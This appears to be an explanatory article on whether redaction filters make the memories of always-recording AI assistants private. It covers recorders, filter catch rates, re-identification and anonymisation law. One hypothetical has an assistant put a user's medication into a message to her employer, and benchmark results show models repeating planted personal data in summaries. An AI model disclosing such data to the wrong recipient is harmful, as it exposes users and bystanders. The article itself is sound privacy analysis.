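# Can pattern-based redaction make the memory of AI agents privacy-safe?

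## What does an always-recording assistant keep, and what does a redaction filter take out?

AI assistants built on language models begin each conversation with no record of the last one, so developers add a memory. This is whatever the assistant stores about past activity and consults later, including captures, transcripts, summaries, profile notes and search indexes. Some assistants build their memory only from their own conversations with the user. An always-recording assistant continuously captures the screen, sound in the room, or clicks and typing, even when no one has asked it for anything. Its memory therefore includes bank pages, medical searches and other people's messages as well as the user's work.

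The usual protection is pattern-based redaction, in which software automatically deletes or masks any text that matches a preset list of types, such as names, email addresses, card numbers and passwords. The remaining text is still usable. How private it is depends on what it contains and what a reader could work out from it.

An invented example helps here. Dana Whitlock is a teacher with a recorder running on her laptop, and this is one entry in its memory:

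> 14 October. Dana Whitlock (dana@school.example) paid with 4111 1111 1111 1111, asked how carbamazepine interacts with grapefruit, prepared Thursday's physics class at the only school in a valley town of 900, and left at 15:40 for her daughter's harp lesson.

The card number is a well-known dummy number that programmers use to test payment software. Doctors prescribe carbamazepine mainly for epilepsy, and grapefruit can raise its level in the blood.

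### From the screen to the reply

Screenpipe, an open-source recorder for personal computers, saves the screen, audio, input, browser details and meeting transcripts to the user's own disk. OpenAI took a similar approach in April 2026 with Chronicle, which captured screenshots at intervals to show its coding agent Codex what the user had been doing. In August OpenAI replaced Chronicle with Computer History, which takes no screenshots and records no sound, according to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT for Mac adds opt-in Computer History feature, replacing Chronicle*. It logs clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps through the macOS accessibility interface, which screen readers also use. Accounts differ on how much of the typing it keeps. *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* (Constantin, 2026) lists keystrokes among the recorded events, while *Computer History* (Vaughan,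 2026) reports that the feature summarises typing instead of keeping it word for word.

On Dana's laptop, Screenpipe or Chronicle would store a screenshot of the checkout page showing her card number, while Computer History would store a list of events around the purchase.

Next, software turns the recording into text. Optical character recognition (OCR) reads words from images, and speech recognition transcribes sound. Where an app exposes its text to the operating system, the recorder can copy it directly, and Screenpipe uses OCR only as a fallback. The image is still kept at this point, so the card number now exists in both the text and the image.

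A language model then writes the summary. Chronicle gave a temporary Codex session selected screenshots, the OCR text, timing information and local file paths, according to OpenAI's *Chronicle*. OpenAI's servers processed these and returned the result to the user's machine as Markdown, a plain-text format. Computer History works in much the same way from its event logs. The reviewer in MacStories' *Hands-On with Computer History* found a new summary every ten minutes and opened one that was almost 700 words long. Under the heading "Important non-obvious context about the user", it listed the documents and websites in use, a screenshot waiting for upload, and the full name of a colleague the reviewer had briefly messaged. At that rate and length, an unbroken eight-hour day would produce 48 files and more than 30,000 words.

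A summary is shorter than the recording, but there is no reason to expect it to be less personal, because the model's job is to pick out what is distinctive. The best count of what gets through comes from Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, which analyses 12,112 memory entries donated by 766 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT wrote these from conversations, so they probably understate what a screen recorder would collect. About 65% held nothing more sensitive than a preference or a project. Names appeared in 14.6%, occupations or employers in 5.8%, locations in 4.2% and family details in 3.7%. Another 5.8% identified somebody other than the user, such as a spouse, a child or a colleague, and more than a quarter of the users had at least one entry of that kind. Two entries contained working credentials word for word: a database username with its password, and an access token for an analytics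 service. Users had visibly requested only 0.6% of the entries. Garimella used a language model to label the entries and calls the work a first pass, so the small percentages could easily change. The finding about credentials depends less on the labelling, because they can be read directly in the entries.

The summaries are kept longer than the raw recordings. Chronicle deleted screen captures older than six hours, though only while it was running. Its summaries stayed until the user removed them, as unencrypted files that other programs on the computer could open. Computer History keeps its event files for up to 48 hours and its summaries, also in plain text, until somebody deletes them. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Codex for Mac now watches your screen to build context* contrasts this with Windows Recall, Microsoft's screenshot memory, which keeps its captures in an encrypted database on the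 device. OpenAI ruled out training its models on Chronicle's screenshots, but it could train on the summaries made from them once Codex had used those summaries in a session, if the user's settings allowed it.

Besides files, a recorder typically keeps database rows, each with a time, an app name and a piece of text. Many systems also compute an embedding for every entry, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A search for "epilepsy medicine" can then find Dana's question about carbamazepine even though they share no words. If the software masks the text only after computing the embedding, the embedding is still based on the unmasked text, and a search for Dana's name may still find the entry.

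Deleting one copy of a fact can also leave others in place. OpenAI warns ChatGPT users that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it. To remove a fact completely, users have to check the memory summary, saved memories, chats, files and connected apps, and OpenAI may keep logs of a deleted memory for up to 30 days.

The last stages are retrieval and use. Suppose Dana asks in December whether she can eat grapefruit marmalade. The assistant searches its store, finds the October entry and gives it to the language model with her question. If that model runs in a data centre, the entry is sent there. MacStories notes that Computer History keeps its files on the user's Mac but sends their contents to OpenAI as part of the request when a question draws on them. Screenpipe users can choose a model that runs on the same computer, in which case nothing leaves it, or a cloud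 model, which receives the selected context. Files that are "stored locally" can therefore still have their contents sent elsewhere.

By late 2026 the largest companies had moved on to agents that act as well as remember. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes dots as always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across the apps a user connects. They are always active rather than always recording the user's screen, but email and calendars can supply many of the same facts. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) draws on internal instructions for Muse, Meta's personal assistant. According to those instructions, Muse maps users and their contacts, including people who do not use it, and shares "anonymized insights" across its system. How well this protects people depends on how Meta anonymises the insights, and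 removing only names would be the weakest form of anonymisation.

### How a filter recognises what to remove

The oldest technique is the text pattern, or regular expression, which describes the shape of a string. The pattern for an email address is roughly "some characters, an @ sign, some more characters, a dot, an ending". It matches dana@school.example but misses "dana at school dot example". A loose version also matches "12.30@2x.png", a common form of screenshot name on high-resolution Macs. Patterns work best when the issuer fixes the format, as with social security numbers and many access keys.

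Some formats carry a built-in test. Payment cards use the Luhn checksum, after the IBM engineer Hans Peter Luhn. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The number passes if the total is divisible by 10. For Dana's card:

| | |
|---|---|
| Card digits | 4 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 |
| After doubling | 8 1 2 1 2 1 2 1 2 1 2 1 2 1 2 1 |

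The 4 becomes 8, seven of the 1s become 2s, and the other eight 1s stay the same. The total is 8 + 14 + 8 = 30, so the number passes and the filter masks it.

The checksum keeps the filter from redacting most order numbers and tracking codes, since only one random string of digits in ten passes. But it can cause misses when the text comes from a picture. If OCR misreads the final 1 as a 7, the total becomes 36 and the number fails. A filter that requires a valid checksum then does not redact the string, even though fifteen of its sixteen digits are correct. Anyone who finds it can use the same arithmetic to repair it. If one digit is wrong, there are only sixteen candidates to try, because at each position exactly one replacement digit makes the total divisible by 10.

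Nearby words help a filter identify strings that it can't validate on their own. Nine digits in a row could be a social security number or a part number, so a filter can give the bare string a low score and raise it when "SSN" or "social security" appears within a few words. This doesn't help when there is no label close by, which is often the case in a chat window or a spreadsheet cell.

Names have no fixed shape. A word list can catch "Dana", but "rose" is also a flower, so the list masks either both Mr Rose and every rose in a gardening note, or neither. Developers therefore train entity detectors, which learn from labelled examples to assign each token (a word or part of a word) a type, using the sentence around it. Screenpipe's *Privacy filter* (2026) describes one that uses OpenAI's privacy-filter model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Screenpipe's developers chose it over plain patterns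 because patterns miss names without context, addresses without postal codes and oddly formatted account numbers. It covers names, email addresses, phone numbers, physical addresses, account numbers, URLs and dates that look personal, and secrets such as access keys. Screenpipe reports a figure of more than 99% on common categories in its own tests, but still tells users not to rely on the filter alone for secrets that must not leak.

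A small language model can also serve as a classifier. It receives the passage with a written instruction, such as to flag anything about health, and returns either the phrases that fit or a yes or no for the whole passage. This could catch the carbamazepine question, which matches no pattern and none of the usual types. But somebody still has to think of each category beforehand, and although health is an obvious one, a developer is unlikely to write a rule for harp lessons.

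Once the software finds an item, it can delete it or replace it with a placeholder such as [PERSON]. Placeholders keep the sentence readable, so the assistant can still tell that somebody paid for something. Some systems number them so that [PERSON_1] is the same person throughout, which lets the assistant, and anyone else who obtains the text, follow who did what over several weeks.

### Where the filter sits

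The same filter protects different things depending on where in the pipeline a developer puts it.

Sensitive data can first be kept out at capture, when the recorder can skip whole apps or websites. Computer History leaves out private browsing, and the MacStories reviewer also excluded three password managers before starting. An item that the recorder never captured cannot leak from any later copy. But exclusion applies to whole windows, and Dana's card number could also appear in an ordinary email from a shop.

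A filter can also act before storage. Codex does this for the memories it builds from its own past sessions. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, it "redacts secrets from generated memory fields". A name or an email address is not normally a secret, so on Dana's entry such a filter might remove only the card number. The memory folder also holds recent inputs and supporting evidence from earlier sessions as well as summaries, and it is unclear whether the redaction covers all of it. OpenAI tells users to review the files before sharing them. Masking before storage also means that Dana can no longer ask which card she paid with.

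Screenpipe's filter works later, when the AI searches the stored data. With the privacy switch on, the app adds an instruction to every search the AI runs, and the filter masks the results before the model receives them. The stored data stays unmasked, so Dana can still see it in full, and so could a thief who copied her disk.

The last chance to redact text is just before it leaves the machine for someone else's server. In Screenpipe, this nearly coincides with the search step. The user can run the filter on the laptop or in a confidential enclave, a remote virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts so that even the hosting company cannot read it. In enclave mode, the unredacted text leaves the laptop and comes back masked. The user's software can check a signed measurement of the enclave's code against the published source, and if the enclave is unreachable, the search fails with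 an error instead of returning unfiltered text. Screenpipe states that nothing persists in the enclave past the request, although its feature explainer also mentions a cache that holds recent redactions for an hour.

Checks at these points are not necessarily meant to protect privacy. Microsoft inspects what its 365 Copilot assistant is about to write to memory, but the classifiers it describes look for malicious instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. Nothing in that description suggests they would stop Dana's entry.

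None of these text filters alters the screenshots. A filter can replace the card number with [ACCOUNT] throughout the extracted text while the screenshot of the checkout page still shows all sixteen digits. Screenpipe now offers a separate model that masks secrets in images, but the user has to enable it.

### The entry after redaction

Suppose the text filter works perfectly on Dana's entry, with Screenpipe's placeholders:

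> 14 October. [PERSON] ([EMAIL]) paid with [ACCOUNT], asked how carbamazepine interacts with grapefruit, prepared Thursday's physics class at the only school in a valley town of 900, and left at 15:40 for her daughter's harp lesson.

The name and the email address were direct identifiers, fields that each point to one person on their own. The card number was a secret, a string that is harmful in itself to disclose. Removing it helps because a thief can't make purchases with a placeholder.

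The redacted entry still contains several indirect identifiers, also called quasi-identifiers, which are facts that many people share but that help single someone out in combination. Thousands of people teach physics, but in a town of 900 with one school, perhaps one or two do, and probably only one of them has a daughter who plays the harp. Linking a record without a name to a particular person is called re-identification. It requires auxiliary information, meaning anything the attacker already knows or can look up and match against the record. A neighbour knows enough to recognise Dana on a first reading, but a stranger would have to search small valley towns and their schools' staff pages, since the entry doesn't name the town.

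Attribute inference, which means working out a fact about a person that the record does not state, is a separate danger. The entry does not mention an illness, but someone who asks how carbamazepine mixes with grapefruit probably takes the drug, most likely for epilepsy, though doctors also prescribe it for nerve pain and bipolar disorder. A reader who already knows whose laptop this is can draw that conclusion without re-identifying anybody. The conclusion may also be wrong, since Dana could have been asking for her daughter. The entry would then point to the illness of a child who did not install the recorder.

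## Safe from whom, and safe from what?

Whether a memory is safe depends on who might read it and what they could do with it. The redacted entry about Dana contains no card numbers for a thief to steal, but a neighbour who reads it may learn that she has epilepsy.

A memory can harm its owner through theft of a secret, re-identification or attribute inference. It can also do harm without any theft or guesswork if a fact reaches the wrong setting, such as when an employer learns what an employee told a doctor. The table matches these harms to the people who might see a memory.

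| Who might see the memory | Do they know whose it is? | Main harm | What removing names and secrets achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief, or a malicious program on the device | Yes | A stolen secret, then attribute inference | A lot for secrets, if it happens before storage; little for the rest |
| The provider and its staff | The company usually does, through the account; an individual reviewer may not | Attribute inference | Hides the owner from a reviewer who sees only the text |
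| Courts and police | Yes | Attribute inference, and information reaching the wrong setting | Very little |
| People and services the agent talks to | Usually, because the agent acts for the owner | Information reaching the wrong setting | Keeps passwords and card numbers out of messages, but not an illness |
| Researchers or developers given a "de-identified" collection | No | Re-identification, then attribute inference | Removes the quickest route to a name, but leaves indirect identifiers |

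On a stolen or infected laptop, secrets are the urgent problem, because a criminal can use a password without reading anything else. The rest of the memory is still useful for fraud. Someone who knows about the harp lessons can pose as the harp teacher and ask Dana to pay the fees into a new bank account.

Staff at a provider may see only fragments. Scientific American's *Is Your Tech Listening?* recounts how an Apple subcontractor who checked whether Siri had switched on correctly told the Guardian in 2019 that accidental activations routinely captured sensitive audio. Apple settled the lawsuit that followed, *Lopez v. Apple*, by offering US owners up to $20 per device, so no court ruled on the allegations. Deleting names from a transcript would have hidden the identities of some speakers from such a listener, but not what they were talking about.

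Courts and police usually start with a person, an account or a device, so they don't need the name in the text. They can use a memory as a timestamped record of what someone did. A note that Dana left at 15:40 could support or undermine her alibi, and no ordinary filter would remove the time. The surest protection in this case is not to keep the record.

### When the name is the missing piece

The last row of the table differs from the others because anyone who opens the memory folder on Dana's laptop, or logs into her account, already knows the entries are about her. Replacing "Dana Whitlock" with [PERSON] hides nothing from that reader, so the harm remains as long as the entry about carbamazepine does.

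If a developer pools entries from a million users to improve the assistant, a researcher who comes across the carbamazepine question would not know who asked it without the name. Deleting the name therefore gives Dana real but incomplete protection. If one user in 2,000 teaches physics, her job alone narrows a million candidates to 500, and her daughter's harp lessons might narrow them to a few. Attackers have identified people in several collections of this kind, and language models now make this easier.

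The same text can move from one situation to the other. The ChatGPT memories that Garimella studied were in personal accounts until their owners donated them, and Meta's "anonymized insights" begin as facts about particular Muse users. A provider that pools memories may also want to link each user's entries with a code. Anyone who identified Dana from one entry would then know that all the linked entries were Dana's.

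Redaction protects some of the other people in a memory better than others. If Dana's memory mentions a stranger who once sold her a bicycle, removing the seller's name protects the seller quite well, even from someone who knows the memory is Dana's. Removing names does much less for people described as "her daughter" or "the head of my school", because a reader who knows whose memory it is can often identify them from the relationship as surely as from a name. Entity detectors do not normally treat such words as identifying.

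### Information in the wrong setting

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum has given the best-known account of how a fact can do harm just by reaching the wrong person. In a 2004 article and her book *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argued that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, such as a clinic, a school or a friendship. On her view, which she calls contextual integrity, people can share information without losing privacy as long as it flows as those norms allow. A full description of a flow includes the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle.

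Dana tells her neurologist that she takes carbamazepine. She is both the subject and the sender, the neurologist is the recipient, and the terms are medical confidentiality. The norms of a clinic allow this, and treatment would be worse without it. Later she asks her assistant to write to the headteacher to say she will be late on Tuesday. The assistant searches its memory, finds the appointment and the question about grapefruit, and mentions both in the message. The subject and the type of information are the same, but the recipient is now her employer, and no duty of medical confidentiality covers the message. The headteacher may wonder whether Dana should drive the school minibus.

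A pattern-based filter examines only one of the five parts, the type of information. If it runs before storage, it cannot take the recipient into account, because nobody has yet asked the assistant to write to anyone. The developer therefore has to choose one rule for every future use. Deleting "carbamazepine" would have kept it out of the message to the school, but also out of an answer to a pharmacist, which could be dangerous because carbamazepine interacts with many other medicines. If the filter kept the word, the assistant could tell the pharmacist, but it would have to judge whether to mention the drug to the school.

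Contextual integrity is hard to apply when people disagree about the norms. A parent might think a headteacher ought to know about a teacher's seizures, and Dana might not. All-day recording is also too new to have settled norms. Nissenbaum's answer is to start from the norms that already govern a setting and to treat a departure from them as a violation unless the new practice better serves that setting's values and purposes. This puts the burden of proof on whoever introduces the recorder, but it doesn't give programmers a rule they could copy into a filter.

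### People who never installed the recorder

Apple announced two listening features for its newest watches in September 2026. They show how a careful company can do much more for the wearer than for everyone else in the room. Live Rewind shows the last 15 seconds of speech as text when the wearer double-presses the watch's crown, and the watch plays a chime to alert people nearby. Siri Recap listens for longer, on a schedule the wearer sets, and summarizes what it hears.

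According to Apple, neither feature keeps any audio. For Siri Recap, a sealed part of the iPhone's chip transcribes the speech and condenses the transcript, ideally to less than half its length. Apple's servers turn the condensed text into a summary and send it back without storing it. The summaries then sync between the wearer's devices under end-to-end encryption, so Apple cannot read them. Wearers can set them to delete automatically after up to seven days.

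This addresses much of the threat from the provider and its staff. Six Colors' *Should your Apple Watch always be listening?* (2026) finds the design well thought out and notes that outside researchers can inspect the server system. Apple paid one of them $150,000 for finding a flaw. Apple also argues that it has no recording to hand over if anybody demands one. That is true of the audio, but the summaries exist until someone deletes them, and police who unlock the phone could read them.

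Siri Recap also has a filter, intended to leave out financial data, government-issued identifiers, login data and "select personal identifiers", though Apple warns that it may miss some. The summaries do not label speakers, even as "Speaker A" and "Speaker B", but a name may appear if somebody says it aloud. The software also favours conversations in which the wearer takes part, based on signals such as how long people speak and how clearly the watch picks up their voices.

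*With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says* (Cox, 2026) describes how the reporter Joseph Cox tested a beta version over the Thanksgiving weekend and in a café the following Monday. About ten minutes after chatting with a barista, he had a summary that included how the barista had bought a video game cheaply. While Cox sat in a corner typing, the watch also summarised the barista's talk with other customers, including their holiday plans, what a group of friends had done while drunk, and the city where the family of someone's girlfriend lived. Cox had not consciously heard some of this. At home, the watch picked up parts of a phone call his partner made in another room and summarised his partner's therapy session, with specifics.

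This was one reporter with one watch and unfinished software, so it doesn't show how often such things happen, only that they can, despite the preference for the wearer's own conversations. None of the details Cox describes is a bank number, a government identifier or a password, so the therapy summary would probably have been the same even if Apple's filter had caught every item on its list.

The lack of speaker labels protects the two groups unequally. Someone who stole the café summary would have trouble finding the customer whose girlfriend's family lives in a certain city. But anyone who knows that the watch belongs to Cox and that he was at home with his partner can guess whose therapy session it recorded. Clients expect what they say in therapy to stay with the therapist, so the breach came when the summary appeared on Cox's wrist, before any thief or company was involved. Encrypting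 the summary afterwards limits how much further it can spread.

In *Watch what you say* (Whittaker, 2026), Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says that Apple's approach largely protects its customers' data and does little for anyone else. Apple tells wearers to consider the people around them, which leaves the decision to the person who benefits from the recording. Bystanders cannot refuse a recording they don't know about. Live Rewind plays a chime, but the notice that a scheduled Siri Recap has started goes to the wearer. Some US states, including Washington, require everyone in a private conversation to consent to a recording. Lawyers have already begun to ask whether software that discards the audio and keeps a summary counts as recording.

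### What the law counts as anonymous

Legal tests of anonymity mostly concern whether someone can identify the person behind the data, which makes them useful for pooled collections. In a personal account, that person is plainly identifiable, even after the text is redacted.

In the United States, the privacy rule under the health law HIPAA comes closest to a recipe for redaction. One of its two routes to de-identified data, Safe Harbor (section 164.514), lists 18 types of identifier to remove, including names, places smaller than a state, dates more exact than a year, phone numbers, email addresses, account numbers, web addresses, fingerprints and full-face photographs. The list also covers identifiers of the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use what remains, alone or with other information, to identify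 the person. The other route requires an expert to determine that the risk of identification is very small.

A filter could apply most of the list to Dana's entry. It would remove her name, her email address, the card number and "14 October". It would leave the medicine, since the purpose is to keep medical facts usable, and the harp lesson. "The only school in a valley town of 900" is harder, because it describes a place without naming it. It might fall under the eighteenth type, any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. The US health department's guidance gives the example of a patient whose occupation is "current President of State University". No text pattern can recognise every unique characteristic, so a person, or a much more capable program, has to judge what belongs to this last type.

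The knowledge requirement is weaker than it may seem, because under the same guidance an organisation can know of studies on re-identification without having actual knowledge that the methods will work on its own data. A company could therefore know the research on how language models identify people and still qualify. HIPAA also binds only health insurers, most health care providers, certain data processors and their contractors. An ordinary maker of screen recorders falls outside it, so if the company advertises that its filter meets Safe Harbor, it is claiming to meet a standard that nobody enforces against it.

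European law has no such list. Recital 26 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which explains how to read the law's definitions, makes identifiability depend on all the "means reasonably likely to be used" by the organisation or anyone else to identify the person. The relevant factors include cost, time, available technology and technological developments. An entry can therefore stop being anonymous because searching has become cheaper, even if its text stays the same.

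The EU's highest court had to decide whose means of identifying people count when judging whether data is personal. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, an EU agency called the Single Resolution Board invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on a decision about compensation. The agency replaced the commenters' names with random codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains that only the agency could link the codes back to people. Data is called pseudonymised when names have been removed but someone can still link it back to people in this way. Several commenters complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte.

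The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. Its press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), gives three main findings. First, a personal opinion relates to its author because it expresses that person's thinking, so a regulator need not analyse its content to establish the link. Second, pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone, since a recipient without the key may be unable to identify anybody. Third, the duty to inform people depends on the position of the organisation that collects the data, at the time it collects it, so the agency had to inform the commenters whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The judges sent the case back to the lower court, so the judgment did not settle the dispute. The case was decided under the data protection law for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements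 and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the GDPR uses identical definitions, so the judgment is relevant to private companies too.

Suppose Dana's provider replaces her account name with a code and sends her entries to an outside firm that tests memory software. The entries are still personal data for the provider, which also has to tell her about the firm, even if the firm could never find out who she is. Whether they are personal data for the firm depends on whether it could reasonably identify her. That is easier with a memory than with a table of codes and numbers, because the firm might recognise Dana from the school and the harp without seeing the key to the code.

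In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing this relative view into the GDPR, by adding to its definition that information is not personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person. Data protection regulators objected, and a draft that circulated among member states in February 2026 dropped the change, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). Tar (2026), in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, describes a narrower version in a September text, which left the general definition alone but stated that pseudonymised data is not personal for an organisation unable to identify the individual. On 21 October the member states announced their common position in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the existing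 definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, so the existing definition still applies.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, also takes the relative view in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), open for consultation since July. Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the chance of re-identification need not be zero, but it must be insignificant. This can be so because identification is impossible, because it would take disproportionate time, cost or effort, or because a law forbids it. A promise in a contract carries less weight than a law, so a provider that shares redacted memories would need more than a clause saying "do not re-identify".

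Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommends imagining a particular attacker. It calls this the "motivated intruder" test in *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* and tells organisations to consider hackers and rogue employees as well as the intended recipients. According to Boyes Turner's *Data anonymisation*, the intruder is reasonably competent, has resources such as the internet, and makes enquiries among people who may know the individual. Anyone with internet access in 2026 can also use a language model, so the test has become harder to pass since the ICO published its guidance in March 2025.

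Redaction is a form of what the ICO calls masking, which means deleting or suppressing certain values. Masking can make people harder to identify, but DAC Beachcroft's *Unlocking the value of data* notes that the ICO does not consider it an anonymisation technique on its own. Dana's entry shows why, since such an intruder could easily do the search through valley towns and school staff pages, and a few phone calls asking about a colleague whose daughter plays the harp could confirm the result.

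## How often does the filter catch what it looks for?

Dana's redacted entry came from an imaginary filter that found every name, address and number on its list. Real filters miss some items they should remove and remove some text they should keep. The catch rate is the share of sensitive items on its list that a filter finds, and precision is the share of its deletions that were right. Neither figure covers the harp lesson or the grapefruit, which were never on the list.

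### Windows Recall's filter

Journalists have looked closely at the filter in Microsoft's Windows Recall, which saves snapshots of the user's screen. Microsoft's *Filtering apps, websites, and sensitive information in Recall* describes a classifier that runs on the user's computer and shares its technology with Purview, the company's software for finding and labelling confidential documents. When the classifier detects something sensitive, Recall discards the whole snapshot, so one card number keeps everything else on that screen out of the memory. Microsoft's *Recall sensitive information filtering* lists well over a hundred types of sensitive information. Most are identity, tax, driving licence or bank account numbers from particular countries, and the rest include credit card numbers, passwords and access keys for Microsoft's Azure cloud. The list does not include names, home addresses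 or illnesses.

In December 2024 the journalist Avram Piltch tried a preview version of Recall with the filter switched on. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers*, Recall saved a Notepad window containing a card number, a username and a password, even though "Capital One Visa" appeared next to the number. It also saved a loan application with a name, birth date and social security number, and a web form Piltch had built that asked for a card number. It left out the card details at two real online shops. Microsoft pointed Piltch to a blog post in which it promised improvements and asked users to report anything the filter should have caught. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) had claimed only that the filter "helps reduce" the storage of passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers.

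Piltch tested Recall again for The Register, which published the results in August 2025. TechRadar's *Don't trust Windows 11's Recall feature?* and Tom's Guide's *Microsoft's Windows Recall is reportedly still capturing passwords and Social Security numbers* give these results:

| On the screen | What Recall left out | What Recall saved |
|---|---|---|
| Invented checkout page with card details | The page with labels such as "enter payment info" | The same page without those labels |
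| Text file of usernames and passwords | The file with the word "password" in it | The file without that word |
| Social security number in a Word document | The number after "My SS#" | The number after "Soc. #" |
| Photo of a passport | The whole photo | The photo partly covered by another window |
| Online banking | Account and routing numbers | Balance and list of deposits |
| PayPal | Account page with recent activity | Login page with the username |

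TechRadar judged the filter much better than in the first test, but it still depended on labels. According to PC Gamer's *New report alleges Microsoft Recall is still screenshotting credit card numbers*, it usually worked when words such as "password" or "pay" were on the screen and often failed when they weren't. Microsoft probably looks for supporting words so that Recall doesn't discard every screen with a long number. The bank balance is a different gap, because Microsoft's list doesn't cover balances.

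One tester trying awkward cases on one laptop can't establish a catch rate. Because Recall encrypts its data, a thief would still have to get past the user's login to see what the filter missed. Piltch's second test seems to be the latest published. Microsoft has since begun testing another design, Project Pantheon. Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*, describes it as a memory app that stores only what the user chooses to save, which would leave a filter far less to catch.

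### Catch rates on tidy text

To measure a catch rate, researchers plant known items in test documents and count how many the filter misses. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested four filters this way on 100 invented résumés containing 900 pieces of personal data. The simplest filter combined text patterns with a rule that deletes the name of the résumé's owner, which the system already knows. The other three added an entity detector for names. One was Presidio, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for finding personal data, and the other two were hybrids that used patterns for everything except names.

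The pattern filter caught 800 of the 900 items, or 88.9%, while the other three caught them all. It missed all 100 names of references, who are listed at the bottom of the résumés and can vouch for the applicants. It caught every item of the other eight kinds, including email addresses, phone numbers, postal codes and birth dates.

Deleting names from a personal memory protects other people more than it protects the owner. A system can know the owner's name in advance, but no pattern will match the other names.

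The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem because the résumés all shared one layout, averaged 523 characters, and drew their references' names from a pool of five. The team had also written a list of exceptions because the detector mistook words such as "jack" in "pallet jack" for people. Yashwant and colleagues expect misses on messier text. Speed is not an obstacle, since the slowest filter typically took 38 milliseconds and the language model call it protected took about nine seconds.

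A filter that scores well on familiar text can miss much more on unfamiliar text. In *PRvL*, Garza, Kotal and colleagues (2025) trained several language models to rewrite text with the personal data masked and compared them with a conventional entity detector. The best language model and the conventional detector both caught about 98% of the personal data in held-out examples from the training collection. Four of the team's systems caught between 69% and 78% when tested on an English collection they had not seen. Newer models would surely do better, but any filter faces a similar change when it moves from its developer's test set to the text on a user's screen.

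OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which Screenpipe uses, has the same problem. OpenAI (2026) reports in the model card that the filter caught 98% of the sensitive tokens in a public benchmark of synthetic documents, with 94% precision. On synthetic medical consultations and legal questions, it caught only 80%, and its precision fell to 41%, partly because that collection counts only the questioner's own details as personal data. Training on a tenth of the collection's training examples raised both figures to 96%. A developer can therefore adapt the filter to new material, but this requires labelled examples, which don't exist for Dana's screen.

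### Why screens and speech are harder

Text on a screen often lacks the labels that filters rely on. OpenAI tested how much this matters with three sets of about 1,200 short English examples. One set had a describing phrase before each item ("this is my home landline number"), another had the phrase after it, and the last had no phrase at all. The filter's catch rates were:

| Type of item | No label | Label after | Label before |
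|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 96.2% | 97.4% | 100% |
| Name | 88.5% | 95.5% | 99.4% |
| Account or card number | 79.7% | 91.6% | 100% |
| Password or access key | 36.1% | 41.6% | 70.8% |
| Phone number | 31.8% | 57.4% | 91.9% |
| Identifying date | 22.0% | 49.6% | 89.4% |
| Street address | 21.4% | 36.8% | 41.4% |
| All types | 58.4% | 70.5% | 86.3% |

An email address has a distinctive shape, so it loses little without a label. A bare phone number could be almost anything.

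*ScreenLeak* (Beaumont, 2026), a benchmark published by Screenpipe, tests filters on 422 short synthetic strings of the kind a screen recorder captures, such as window titles and OCR text. It counts a string as safe only if the filter finds everything sensitive in it. Simple patterns made 33.9% of strings safe, Presidio 35.4%, Google's commercial redaction service 37.7% and the unmodified OpenAI filter 38.6%. Screenpipe's own retrained version of the OpenAI filter reached 80.9%, which Screenpipe later raised to 86.7%.

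Screenpipe, a vendor, designed this test and entered its own product in it. The test also counts company names and code repositories, which the standard tools are not designed to find, so the low scores partly reflect a longer list of targets. But the same OpenAI model has scored 98% on synthetic documents, 80% on medical and legal questions, 58% on items without labels and 39% on Beaumont's stricter count. A catch rate, including Screenpipe's figure of more than 99%, means little without a description of the text tested.

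The best scores on the fragments, between 88% and 91%, came from large general models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. These run in their makers' data centres, so anyone using one as a filter would first have to send it the unredacted text. A model that recognises personal data may also still repeat it in a summary. Beaumont gave the same three models tasks involving screens with planted personal data, then asked for a brief summary or next step. Depending on the model, they repeated some of the data in 36%, 64% or 80% of cases. These figures are rough because each model had only 25 cases, but memories such as Chronicle's consist of this kind of summary.

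Transcribing speech changes personal data in other ways. If Dana reads her card number aloud, the transcript may contain "four one one one" in words, which a pattern for sixteen digits can't match and the Luhn checksum can't test. OpenAI's filter caught 67% of items in examples with spelled-out digits, and 63% when odd spacing broke up the characters, as can happen with OCR. When the examples spelled letters as "charlie" and "oscar", it caught 69%, but almost three quarters of what it masked was wrong, since many of those code words are also names. These were generated sentences, and real transcripts also contain misheard words. If the software transcribes a surname as an ordinary word, the filter has no name to find, but a friend reading the transcript may still guess who it is.

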